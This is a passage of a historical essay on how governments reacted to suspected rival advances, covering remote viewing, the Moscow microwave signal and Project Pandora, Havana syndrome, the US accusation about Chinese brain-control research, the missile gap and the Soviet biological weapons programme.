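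The results also encouraged people to continue, because almost every set of viewings contained a few striking details among the mistakes, and people remembered those details. The service was free, so users had no reason to complain. They told the evaluators they were "grasping at straws" on very hard problems and hoped something useful might turn up. Two organisations said they would be willing to pay a low price.

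Kress thought that the sponsors' impatience had prevented a clear answer. Intelligence and military agencies pressed for applications before anyone had shown that the effect was repeatable. Hyman pointed out that secrecy had also kept other laboratories from criticising the methods or repeating the experiments, and that twenty years of research had yielded only ten adequate experiments.

The Soviet threat made the programme harder to cancel, because the Soviets might have succeeded where the Americans failed, with better viewers or a better method. Its supporters could therefore justify it as a way to assess the threat, even if it produced no useful intelligence, for as long as somebody in Washington thought remote viewing might be real.

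## Suspected weapons against the brain: Moscow, Havana and China

MKUltra and Stargate both began with reports about what the Soviets might be learning to do. On three other occasions, American officials suspected a rival of using or building a device that acts on the brain. The first suspicion had an unusually solid basis, because someone was aiming a beam at American diplomats in Moscow.

### The Moscow Signal

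The United States moved its Moscow embassy into a new building in the spring of 1953 and soon detected microwaves reaching it from outside. The microwaves continued, on and off, for about 25 years. American officials called them the Moscow Signal.

The fullest public account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Microwave irradiation of the U.S. Embassy in Moscow* (1979). The State Department did little about the beam until the early 1960s, when the embassy got equipment that could measure it properly. From 1963 to 1975 the beam ran for about a third of the time and reached about 5 microwatts per square centimetre on the west face of the building, where it was strongest. Later beams from the east and south sometimes reached 18 microwatts per square centimetre.

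At its peak, the signal was nearly twice the Soviet safety limit for workers, which was 10 microwatts. It was still far too weak to hurt anyone by the American standard. The recommended American limit for workers was 10,000 microwatts, because most American scientists thought microwaves could do harm only by heating the body.

Soviet and East European scientists had been publishing experiments on microwaves and behaviour since the 1930s, and some reported effects at levels too low to cause heating. Nobody in the United States had confirmed these results, and few Americans had read them. One theory in Washington was that the Soviets "knew something we didn't know", as the journalist Sharon Weinberger told Isikoff (2022) in *How a Soviet plot to beam the U.S. Embassy with microwaves*. The belief in a Soviet lead was more reasonable here than in most cases, since the Soviets had certainly done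 more research on the subject and were running the beam.

The White House told the State Department, the CIA and the Pentagon to find out what the threat was "and stop it", according to the *Justification Memorandum for Project PANDORA* (1965) from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. ARPA investigated what the beam might do to people.

The people in the embassy knew nothing about this. The State Department took blood samples from them to look for damaged chromosomes, and called the research the "Moscow Viral Study" so that nobody would worry. The study's director classed 43 per cent of the exposed group as high-risk or suspect, but he also gave those ratings to 38 per cent of the samples taken before people went to Moscow. Three outside geneticists looked at his slides and rejected his conclusions. The department did not tell its staff about the microwaves until 1976, four years after the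 press had reported them.

### Project Pandora

ARPA's research, Project Pandora, began in 1965 at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. Scientists trained monkeys to press levers for food, then exposed them to an imitation of the Moscow Signal for ten hours a day and watched for changes in how they performed the task. To get results quickly, they ran the equipment close to its maximum, between 4 and 5 milliwatts per square centimetre, which is roughly 900 times the usual level at the embassy.

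The first results looked alarming. Intel Today's *Microwave Weapons* (2018) reproduces a December 1966 memo about a monkey that slowed down on the twelfth day of exposure and stopped working on the thirteenth, apparently in a deep sleep. It was back to normal three days after the beam was turned off. When the beam was turned on again, the monkey deteriorated sooner.

Richard Cesaro, the ARPA official in charge, wrote that there was "no question" that the signal had affected the animal's central nervous system. But he stressed that he had tested only one monkey and could draw no general conclusion until he had tested another. If the second monkey reacted in the same way, he wanted an investigation into whether weak microwaves could control human behaviour, and a national research programme, since the Soviets had had one for more than ten years.

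By September 1967 Cesaro was more confident. In ARPA's *Project BIZARRE* (1967), he reported that modulated microwaves, which vary in a pattern as the Moscow Signal did, had disrupted monkeys after 10 to 19 days. Unmodulated microwaves of the same strength had no effect in up to 30 days. He recommended studying the control of human behaviour "for potential weapon applications".

The same memo contained the answer to the White House's question. New measurements in Moscow had never exceeded 0.05 milliwatts, and monkeys showed no decline in performance below 1 milliwatt, twenty times as much. A CIA analyst wrote that month that people exposed to the signal were "at no risk of injury". Cesaro had only measured lever-pressing, so he couldn't rule out subtler effects, but the most direct evidence was reassuring. He responded by proposing a weapon, much as the CIA had kept looking for a brainwashing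 drug in the 1950s after learning that the communists didn't have one.

### The review panel

In 1968 the project set up a science advisory committee, with most members from outside the government. That December Major Joseph Sharp, who had run the experiments, told the committee that two monkeys had lost some of their learned skills after 11 to 21 days of exposure.

The committee decided that it needed human subjects. Monkeys could show whether they still pressed the right lever, but they couldn't report feeling anxious or depressed, and the Soviets might have been trying to change people's moods. The first human study, Big Boy, compared sailors who worked near the radar on the deck of the aircraft carrier *Saratoga* with others who worked below. It found no significant differences in performance, psychology or health. The radar was weaker than the researchers had expected, mostly under a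 third of a milliwatt, though still far stronger than the beam in Moscow.

Walter Reed then proposed a laboratory test on eight people, using the same signal at the same strength as with the monkeys. ARPA's *Minutes of Pandora Meeting of May 12 1969* (1969) record that the planners chose to assume the signal had an effect and design the study to bring it out, rather than test whether it had one. Separate doctors would look after the subjects' health, but would hear only that the study was checking Soviet reports about weak radiation, a cover story that was close to the truth and left out only the embassy.

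The assumption did not last the summer. Major James McIlwain, who had taken over from Sharp, reviewed the laboratory records and ran more tests. In one series, two monkeys did 250 to 500 simple learning tests a day, and the signal made no visible difference. Four more monkeys on a harder schedule gave the same result.

Stephen Lukasik, then ARPA's deputy director, also got an outside opinion. RAND's *Review of Project Pandora Experiments* (1969) concluded that the data contained no evidence that the signal changed behaviour. The monkeys did perform worse on some days, but most of the changes were very small or came the day after a serious equipment failure. The food pellet dispenser also broke down often, which could have led the monkeys to stop pressing the lever.

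The RAND reviewer also found only one run with plain, unmodulated microwaves, and that run was several years old. Cesaro's contrast between modulated and plain microwaves was the best reason to think the Moscow Signal was special, but the plain-microwave half of the contrast apparently depended on that single run.

In a third review, the psychologist Joseph Kubis tried to explain why Sharp and McIlwain disagreed. Kubis thought that Sharp had been looking, legitimately, for leads worth following up, but Sharp's experiments had no control animals and too few subjects to support a conclusion. In January 1970 the committee agreed that Pandora had failed to answer its question either way. The committee still thought the research should proceed with human experiments, despite grave doubts about the ethics.

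ARPA ended the project that March. The human tests never took place because the Pentagon was worried about informed consent requirements that were still taking shape. Fifteen years earlier, the CIA had given LSD to people without telling them.

### Was there a "brain weapons arms race"?

Pandora cost $4,615,000 over about five years, or a little under $1 million a year, which is about the same as the remote-viewing programme. Spending at that level makes it an exploratory programme, even though the White House had asked for the research. Allowing for inflation, the Manhattan Project spent roughly 700 times as much in an average year.

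Weinberger writes that a secret "brain weapons arms race" followed the discovery of the signal. Cesaro's memo partly supports this, and even the sceptical RAND reviewer mentioned that a study of microwaves as "a weapon or interrogation device" could go ahead at a lower level of secrecy. But these proposals don't show that a weapons programme existed. In a letter of September 1977, published by the National Security Archive, the agency, by then called DARPA, told the Senate that it knew of no past or present Pentagon research into microwaves as a means of mind control. It also said it had no evidence that Eastern bloc scientists were working on such a weapon.

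The letter is incomplete because it left out Cesaro's recommendation. The Army had also destroyed some classified project records in 1973. Senate investigators found no motive for this beyond routine disposal, and in 1978 they obtained copies of the classified documents that remained. The surviving papers fit a defensive test better than an arms race. One senior official wanted to turn the project into an offensive programme, but the poor quality of his evidence probably stopped him. American researchers returned to the idea after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Isikoff, they hoped to beam sounds or words into the heads of terrorists, as a "voice of God", but this came to nothing either.

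### What the beam was for, and whether it hurt anyone

The Soviets never explained the microwave signal. After the American ambassador in Moscow developed leukaemia and blamed the signal, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador in December 1975. President Gerald Ford wrote to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that the microwaves were an unacceptable hazard. The Soviet foreign minister called the matter an "imaginary issue", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Records Detail Diplomatic Efforts to End Microwave Radiation* (2022).

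The most widely accepted explanation today is eavesdropping. In the early 1950s American officials found a listening device hidden in a carved Great Seal that the Soviets had given the ambassador. It worked only when someone outside aimed radio waves at it, and the Moscow Signal may have powered similar devices. The signal could also have been meant to interfere with American equipment, and a State Department cable from the National Security Archive confirms that it jammed radio frequencies. Either purpose would explain why the Soviets kept it running for 25 years despite no sign that it affected the diplomats' minds.

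The best evidence on health comes from a 1978 Johns Hopkins University study, which compared 1,719 people who had worked at the Moscow embassy with 2,460 from American posts elsewhere in Eastern Europe. Both groups had much lower death rates than the general population, and the Moscow group's rate was slightly lower than the other group's. The Moscow staff reported more depression, irritability, memory loss and difficulty concentrating, but these complaints were most common among those with the least exposure, which suggests that worry or life in Moscow caused them.

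The Senate report acknowledged that records of individual radiation exposure were unreliable, and many of the staff were still too young for slow-growing diseases to have appeared. The study's director therefore recommended examining the 400 people from the period of strongest exposure every two years for a decade. Mothershead and colleagues, writing in an American military journal, found no sign that these examinations took place.

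The signal ended in January 1979, reportedly because of a fire in one or more of the buildings it came from.

### Havana syndrome

In late 2016 American diplomats in Havana began to fall ill in a way that reminded many officials of Moscow. Most of those affected heard a loud grating noise and felt pressure in their ears for about 30 seconds, according to The Washington Times (2026). Afterwards they had ringing ears, vertigo, nausea and trouble thinking. American staff in China, Austria, Germany, Vietnam and elsewhere made similar reports. More than 1,500 officials have now reported symptoms, according to the CBS News report *Device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome obtained by U.S. government*. The government calls the cases "anomalous health incidents".

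Nobody had detected a beam in Havana, so the Americans were looking for a signal that could explain the symptoms. In Moscow they had found the signal first and then looked for symptoms it might have caused.

Early scientific opinion favoured a physical cause. Brain scans published in 2019 showed differences in the white matter of people who had served in Havana. In December 2020 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that directed pulses of radio energy were the most plausible mechanism, as quoted in Microwave News' *Moscow embassy*. A panel of experts working for the intelligence agencies agreed in 2022 that such pulses could plausibly explain some cases. The panel thought a device small enough to hide, running on batteries or mains electricity, could send the pulses through a wall, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Havana Syndrome* (2024).

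Both groups were asking what could have caused the symptoms, but neither had found a device or a culprit. The evidence from brain scans also weakened in March 2024, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published scans of more than 80 patients and found no consistent difference from healthy people in similar jobs.

In March 2023, the intelligence agencies tried to settle who was responsible with a joint intelligence estimate. Most concluded that a foreign adversary was "very unlikely" to be the culprit. CNN's Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* that the cases were difficult to assess partly because people reported many different symptoms and some had medical tests only long after they fell ill. Officials said that the vast majority of cases had other explanations.

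William Burns, then director of the CIA, had expected his investigators to find that Russia was behind the incidents. He gradually changed his mind as they kept finding nothing definite. This counts in the estimate's favour, because he had started out believing the opposite.

An update in January 2025 kept the main conclusion, but two agencies moved away from it because of new reporting on foreign weapons research. According to the declassified text, one agency saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had *used* a new weapon or prototype on a small number of Americans. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had *developed* such a device, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported cases. Press reports often miss this difference and say that both agencies put the odds of foreign responsibility at roughly even. The second judgement may matter more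 for the question of when fear leads to a programme, because a state can want to match a weapon even if nobody has used it.

### The withdrawal of the estimates

On 11 June 2026 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, withdrew both estimates. The memo accused analysts of leaving out intelligence that did not fit, suppressing other views and relying on an "ethically flawed" medical study. It also said they had limited the collection of new intelligence to protect a conclusion "which relied on absence of evidence". In a 2024 report, Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee had made similar charges and called it increasingly likely that a foreign adversary was behind some of the incidents. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the 2023 estimate had misrepresented NIH research, according to New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction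 of Havana Syndrome assessment*.

The charge about limited collection is the most serious. Finding nothing is evidence only if the searchers looked hard, so if managers discouraged them from looking, "very unlikely" was too strong. Outsiders can't tell whether managers did this, because the relevant intelligence is still secret.

No new judgement replaced the withdrawn one. Gabbard ordered further work, but she was about to leave office, and Lillis reported that it was unclear whether a new investigation would follow. Some people outside government still argue that the incidents were attacks. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, has linked them to a unit of Russian military intelligence, and in December 2026 WXXI News' *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026) introduced a new book that makes a similar case.

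An attack remains possible in a few cases. Ordinary illness or stress does not easily explain the sudden noise and pressure that some people describe, though a frightening rumour can shape how people remember such experiences. A campaign that injured 1,500 officials around the world seems much less likely, because it would have given investigators hundreds of chances to catch an attacker.

### The device in the backpack

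In the last weeks of the Biden administration, Homeland Security's investigations branch secretly bought a device that may be a weapon of the suspected kind, using more than $10 million of Pentagon money. The device fits in a backpack, gives off pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian components. The Pentagon then spent more than a year testing it, according to The News International's *Pentagon bought device some investigators suspect is linked to Havana Syndrome* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report based on four unnamed sources.

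Officials had long doubted that such a small device could be powerful enough to cause the injuries, and CNN reported in January that this was still a central question. The tests could show whether this device can injure a person at a realistic distance. If it can, such an attack is possible, but investigators would still need evidence that a device had been near a victim. A failure wouldn't rule out that somebody has a better device. In June Lillis still described strong disagreement among analysts, so the purchase evidently hadn't settled the matter.

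The official response has grown since then. According to *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026), a commentary that favours the weapon theory, the Pentagon announced in July that it had paid nearly $3 million to people affected and renamed its investigating team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team. The new name implies that directed energy is the cause, which is part of what the team is supposed to investigate. Biddle (2026) reported in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* that a government task force also includes Anomaly 6, a company that tracks people through their phones.

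All of this work is defensive, and no public evidence shows that fear of Havana syndrome has led the United States to build such a weapon. But the government now has a device that some of its officials think can injure people by acting on their heads, and a team that studies how such devices work. Pandora was in a similar position, with much worse equipment, when Cesaro suggested looking into weapons in 1967.

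### China's "purported brain-control weaponry"

The third case is a US accusation against China that involves no beam, patients or captured device. On 16 December 2021 the US Commerce Department put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its research institutes on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The official notice explained in one sentence that the academy and its institutes used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, "to include purported brain-control weaponry".

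The notice did not describe a weapon or specify which institute was working on one. To list an organisation, officials need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it threatens American security or foreign policy. They presumably had some intelligence, but they didn't publish it, and the word "purported" suggests they were not certain of it.

The public evidence is mostly Chinese military writing. According to the American analysts Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick, He Fuchu, then the academy's president, argued in 2015 that biotechnology would become decisive for national defence, in areas from new materials to "brain control" weapons. As president, he could direct research towards such weapons, but his argument doesn't show that anyone had built any. American officials had also predicted mind-control weapons when they had none, for example in Cesaro's memo.

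The phrase is ambiguous. The Chinese word *naokong* can mean controlling somebody's brain, but it can also describe a machine that a person operates with brain signals. In the second sense, a drone that a soldier steers by thought would be a "brain-control weapon", though it would not affect an enemy's mind. It would use a brain–computer interface, a technology that many laboratories work on openly. The notice does not make clear which meaning the Commerce Department intended.

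The American government tried to slow China down by restricting its supplies, rather than by running a defensive test or an offensive programme. This required no research and very little money. The government was already funding its own research on brain–computer interfaces. In 2018, three years before the listing, DARPA had announced a programme to develop interfaces that need no surgery, so that soldiers could, for example, control drones. News of that programme might have influenced Chinese officials' views on which country was ahead.

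## Perceived gaps in weapons that worked: missiles and biological weapons

In the late 1950s American officials feared a Soviet lead in a weapon that worked, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. They expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds within a few years, but in September 1961 they concluded that it could launch only 10 to 25 at the United States. A decade later Soviet leaders secretly expanded their biological weapons programme, even though the United States had closed its own. They apparently believed that the American programme continued.

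With telepathy, officials could be wrong about the rival, the technology, or both. Missiles and biological weapons worked, so the mistakes were about what the rival was doing with them.

### From bombers to Sputnik

The "missile gap" followed a similar scare about bombers. Haydn Belfield writes in *Are you really in a race?* that between 1954 and 1957 American intelligence put the number of Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, and that the United States built its own fleet up to more than 2,500. The Soviets had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never made more than 93, but the M-4 was only one type of bomber. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have 135 heavy bombers of all types and 1,100 medium bombers by mid-1960. The fear of a bomber gap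 was mistaken, but the error was smaller than the M-4 figures suggest.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, describe the launch as a psychological shock to the American public. It was also evidence of Soviet missile capability. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), analysts reasoned that a rocket able to launch the Soviet satellites could also carry a warhead thousands of miles. But they could not tell from the satellites how many missiles the Soviets would build.

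On 7 November the Security Resources Panel, a group of outside experts, presented what became known as the Gaither Report, after the panel's first chairman. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the study had begun in April as part of an inquiry into fallout shelters. The panel warned President Eisenhower that the Soviets had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development" and that by 1959 they might be able to destroy most of the Strategic Air Command's (SAC) nuclear bombers on the ground (Security Resources Panel, 1957). The threat of retaliation by these bombers was America's main protection against attack.

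The panel wanted the first American ICBM force to have 600 missiles instead of the planned 80. Its most urgent measures, which also included protecting the bombers, would cost $19 billion over five years, or $3.8 billion a year. That was a tenth of the defence budget. By the panel's own figures, it was also about 0.85 per cent of national output, twice the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

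The panel admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. It did know that the Soviets had recently built few long-range jet bombers, and it took this as a sign that they were shifting their effort to long-range missiles. The inference was reasonable and partly right, but the panel was treating the failure of the bomber forecast as evidence for the missile forecast, when a large number of new bombers would also have been alarming.

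The Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976), a committee of Congress, wrote that few documents had influenced American strategic thinking as much as the Gaither Report. But neither the report nor Sputnik started the American ICBM programme. The defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told Eisenhower in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* that the Atlas missile made its first successful flight on 17 December 1957. This was already its third test flight. The fear of a gap could therefore only enlarge or speed up an existing programme.

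### Forecasts without launch sites

In December 1957 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have ten prototype ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought 100 could follow about a year later, and 500 two or three years after the first ten. Before that autumn they had expected the first missiles only in 1960 or 1961, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. That earlier forecast proved more accurate, since by 1961 most of the agencies dated the first operational missiles to about January 1960, and the Army and Navy thought even that was too early.

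The agencies issued joint estimates but recorded their disagreements. The table gives their figures for Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961, except for the main figure in the last row, which is for September. The August 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memo.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
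| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | no dissent | about 50 |

Until the last of these estimates, nobody had definitely found a Soviet ICBM site apart from the test range. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the August 1960 estimate, acknowledged this and added that the agencies could not identify any troops training to use the missiles either. The agencies relied on calculations in place of the missing evidence.

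The CIA's June estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), calculated that about 100 launchers would give Soviet planners a moderate assurance of severely damaging SAC's air bases in a single salvo. To hit American missile sites and other defences as well, they would need 300 to 500. The analysts warned that these figures were very sensitive to their assumptions, and that they had been forced to use American ideas of how much damage was enough.

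The analysts also calculated how many missiles the Soviets could make. A large factory turning out 10 to 15 missiles a month could have produced 200 to 300 by mid-1961, leaving 125 to 200 for military use after tests and space launches. The analysts had not found the factory, although they had narrowed the search to a few large plants. Neither calculation could show whether Soviet leaders had decided to build a big force quickly, which was the main thing the Americans needed to know.

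By June 1961 the agencies had looked into about 100 suspected areas and ruled out most of them. About a dozen remained, none confirmed. The CIA's analysts said they could not tell whether the Soviets had hidden their sites well or had built very few.

The Army's intelligence chief had objected to this attitude the year before. He argued that much of the evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". By June 1961 the Army and Navy had a fuller argument. The Soviet missile was about twice the size of Atlas, needed a railway, and ran on fuel that could not be stored in it. Building its launch sites was a major undertaking, and the two services thought American intelligence would have noticed any substantial programme.

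This is a sound way to treat a failed search. Suppose, for illustration, that searchers would miss a large programme one time in five and a small one four times in five. Finding nothing would then multiply the odds of a small programme, relative to a large one, by four. The Army and Navy were making the same kind of argument. The CIA officials who discounted their failed search for brainwashing methods in 1952 had a better excuse than the missile analysts, because an interrogation technique is much easier to hide than a launch site with a railway line.

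The Air Force drew the opposite conclusion. Its intelligence chief thought Soviet secrecy showed how important the missiles were, and expected twenty more suspected areas to reveal a sizeable programme. He also believed the Soviets wanted world domination and would therefore seek clear military superiority. The Air Force operated America's bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet force helped justify its budget, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. These interests probably affected all three services' judgement, though they don't show that anyone was dishonest.

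Soviet leaders encouraged the error. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". A footnote in the June 1961 estimate was much more accurate. It cited clandestine reports that senior Soviet officers had called the supposed hundreds of ICBMs "idle talk" meant to impress the West, although they expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds eventually.

### The satellite photographs

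The CIA's Corona satellites photographed the Soviet Union from space. *Proyecto Corona*, a copy of a declassified document collection, lists a mission of 18 August 1960. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, notes that the early satellites were unreliable and that weather limited what they could photograph. Ten months after that mission, the estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers.

In the summer of 1961 analysts learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled installations at the test range, so they knew what to look for. By September they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. On 6 September the CIA said in a memo, now in the Office of the Historian's collection, that the estimate of 50 to 100 was "probably too high". On 21 September the agencies cut it to 10 to 25.

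The new estimate was *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Censors removed much of its description of the new evidence, but Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, credit technology with resolving the question. Analysts had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected, and had ruled out many of the areas previously under suspicion. The low estimate was only a few working launchers, at the test range and perhaps at Plesetsk in the north. The high estimate allowed for sites that the photographs had missed.

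The analysts thought that the first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and that Soviet leaders had therefore decided in about 1958 to build only a few and develop a smaller successor. Meanwhile, the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The agencies' earlier estimate of that force had been nearly right. The Soviet Union had put a great deal of effort into missiles, but not mainly into the intercontinental ones that Americans feared most.

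Many accounts give a more dramatic number. Belfield writes that the June 1961 estimate found four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, when the United States had about forty. His source is the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND. But the June estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, and the published text of the September estimate gives 10 to 25. Four may well be the right count for Plesetsk, and it fits the low end of the September range. Attributing it to June, though, hides how wrong most of the agencies still were that summer, after nearly a year of satellite photography.

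### The American build-up continues

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, let the Soviets know in a speech that Washington no longer believed in a missile gap. The American build-up continued. Two days after the September estimate, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had a draft memo for President Kennedy recommending long-range nuclear forces for 1963 to 1967, according to the National Security Archive. Belfield says the United States did not slow down on ICBMs between 1960 and 1962.

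By then American planners had reasons to want more missiles even if the United States was not behind. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a National Security Council meeting on 20 July 1961, two months before the estimate fell to 10–25. It reports that some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected the United States to have outright missile superiority by late 1963, perhaps enough for a successful first strike. The June estimate is consistent with this. It included a calculation that the Soviets would need several thousand launchers to threaten the hardened missile sites the United States planned to have from 1963.

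Continuing was also defensible, because the September estimate had lowered only the figure for the current Soviet force. The agencies still expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 and thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred. In October 1963 they predicted 205 to 235 by mid-1964, according to a later estimate from the Office of the Historian. By October 1972 the figure was 1,527, according to an estimate held by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified files. The forecasters of the 1950s were right to expect a large Soviet force, but they expected it several years too early. Some of the Soviet growth was probably a response to American missiles, since the agencies expected Soviet plans to depend on what the United States built.

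### Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 treaty

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. The government destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and in April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. The original British draft provided for inspections, but the two superpowers took them out, so each had to decide whether to trust the other.

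The Soviet leadership did the reverse of what it had promised. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971.

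Part of the reason seems to have been that the Soviets expected the Americans to cheat. According to *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, Soviet officials were completely convinced that the United States was violating the treaty, because they would have done the same. Belfield adds that they thought the Americans were ahead in genetics. The suspicion had some basis at first, since the United States had run a large programme until 1969 and the treaty gave the Soviets no way to check that it had stopped.

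American officials may have made the suspicion worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons research. Leitenberg reports that after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out about this until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asks whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

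The messages reached Moscow during the period when Soviet leaders made their decision, but nobody has shown that the messages influenced it. Leitenberg notes that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention them. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because officials writing fifteen years later had little reason to explain why the expansion began, and the records from the time of the decision are still secret. If the deception did influence the decision, it worked like the *Nautilus* hoax, except that the false story came from the American government.

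Fear of the United States cannot be the whole explanation. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. Zilinskas traces it to the epidemics of the First World War and the Russian Civil War. He also thinks Soviet biologists wanted the expansion because their science had fallen badly behind and they could "play the military card" to get support for modern genetics. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, along with General Staff officers and officials in charge of military industry. MKUltra also had insiders with their own reasons for wanting the work.

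According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence did not find an American offensive biological weapons programme between 1971 and 1992 because none existed. The Soviet programme continued despite two decades of failed searches.

### A large secret in peacetime

Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran other parts. Together they had 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, and a large military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were meant to begin mass production if a major war seemed likely.

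The programme's size is clearer from its sites than from its payroll, because the official documents remain classified. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists and administrators who worked for Biopreparat, some of whom defected, while others stayed in Russia and told their stories after 1991. Even Biopreparat's managers, Zilinskas points out, lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions, so they could help run the programme for years without knowing why it existed.

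The Soviet programme went beyond exploration, with the approval of the national leadership and a network of facilities spread over several ministries. Without budget figures, it is hard to say whether it took as large a share of resources as a crash programme would, but it shows that a government can keep a very large effort secret without the cover of a world war. It ran for about seventeen years after the treaty was signed before a senior insider revealed it to the West, compared with about four years for the Manhattan Project.

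Signs of the programme had appeared before then, when an anthrax outbreak killed between 66 and 300 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected a secret weapons programme, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. American intelligence could not establish from this what the programme was or how large it had become.

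In October 1989 the director of a major research facility defected to Britain. The British and American governments protested to Moscow the following March, then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it. In 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it had existed and promised to end it, but left the officers who had run it in their posts. That September, after more defections, the United States and Britain said the work was continuing. Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that it was purely defensive, and Leitenberg reports that the three main military facilities remained closed to outsiders.

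### Were these races a mistake?

Belfield thinks the missile and biological programmes, like the Manhattan Project, were races against rivals who were not competing. Their main effect was to hasten dangerous weapons and make the world less safe. He estimates that fear of the missile gap brought American ICBMs forward by about five years, and he blames secrecy for letting the mistake persist, because people who doubted the gap could not argue their case in public. He advises experts to make sure a race exists before joining it.

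The five-year figure is probably too high for the missile itself, since Atlas was already flying when the Gaither panel reported, but it is more plausible for the number of missiles. Despite the secrecy, senior officials could read the Army's and Navy's objections, which the top-secret estimates set out at length, but they chose to believe higher figures.

Belfield also relies on Ellsberg's view that the tiny Soviet force cast doubt on the idea of a Soviet drive for world conquest. Ellsberg reasoned that if Khrushchev had wanted to disarm the United States, he would have built many more missiles while he had the chance. The small force is some evidence of restraint, but it could also be explained by a production problem, since the September 1961 estimate suggests that the first missile was poorly suited to being built in large numbers. The later Soviet build-up makes this second explanation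 more plausible.

A reader who replied to Belfield's essay objected that it judged people in hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German atomic bomb, and in 1957 the Soviets seemed about to dominate in rockets. The reader argued that under that much uncertainty, officials should weigh how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

As a rough rule, a response is worth making if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the rival really is ahead, *L* is the loss that the response would prevent if so, and *C* is the cost of responding. Even if *p* is only 5 per cent, the response is worth making when the loss is more than twenty times the cost. The loss from a surprise attack that destroyed America's bombers could easily be that large.

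The rule supports some of the Gaither panel's recommendations better than others. Spreading the bombers over more airfields and getting them into the air faster made a surprise attack less tempting, whether the Soviets had ten missiles or five hundred. For the purchase of 600 ICBMs, however, *C* had to include the chance of frightening the Soviets into building more of their own. That also made better intelligence, which the panel did request, very valuable, since knowing the right number of Soviet missiles could save billions of dollars.

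Belfield largely accepts the objection. He says the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible given what people knew, and he mostly objects that the work continued after better information arrived. I think that is the more serious charge, because once *p* has fallen, the original justification no longer covers the programme and somebody ought to supply a new one.

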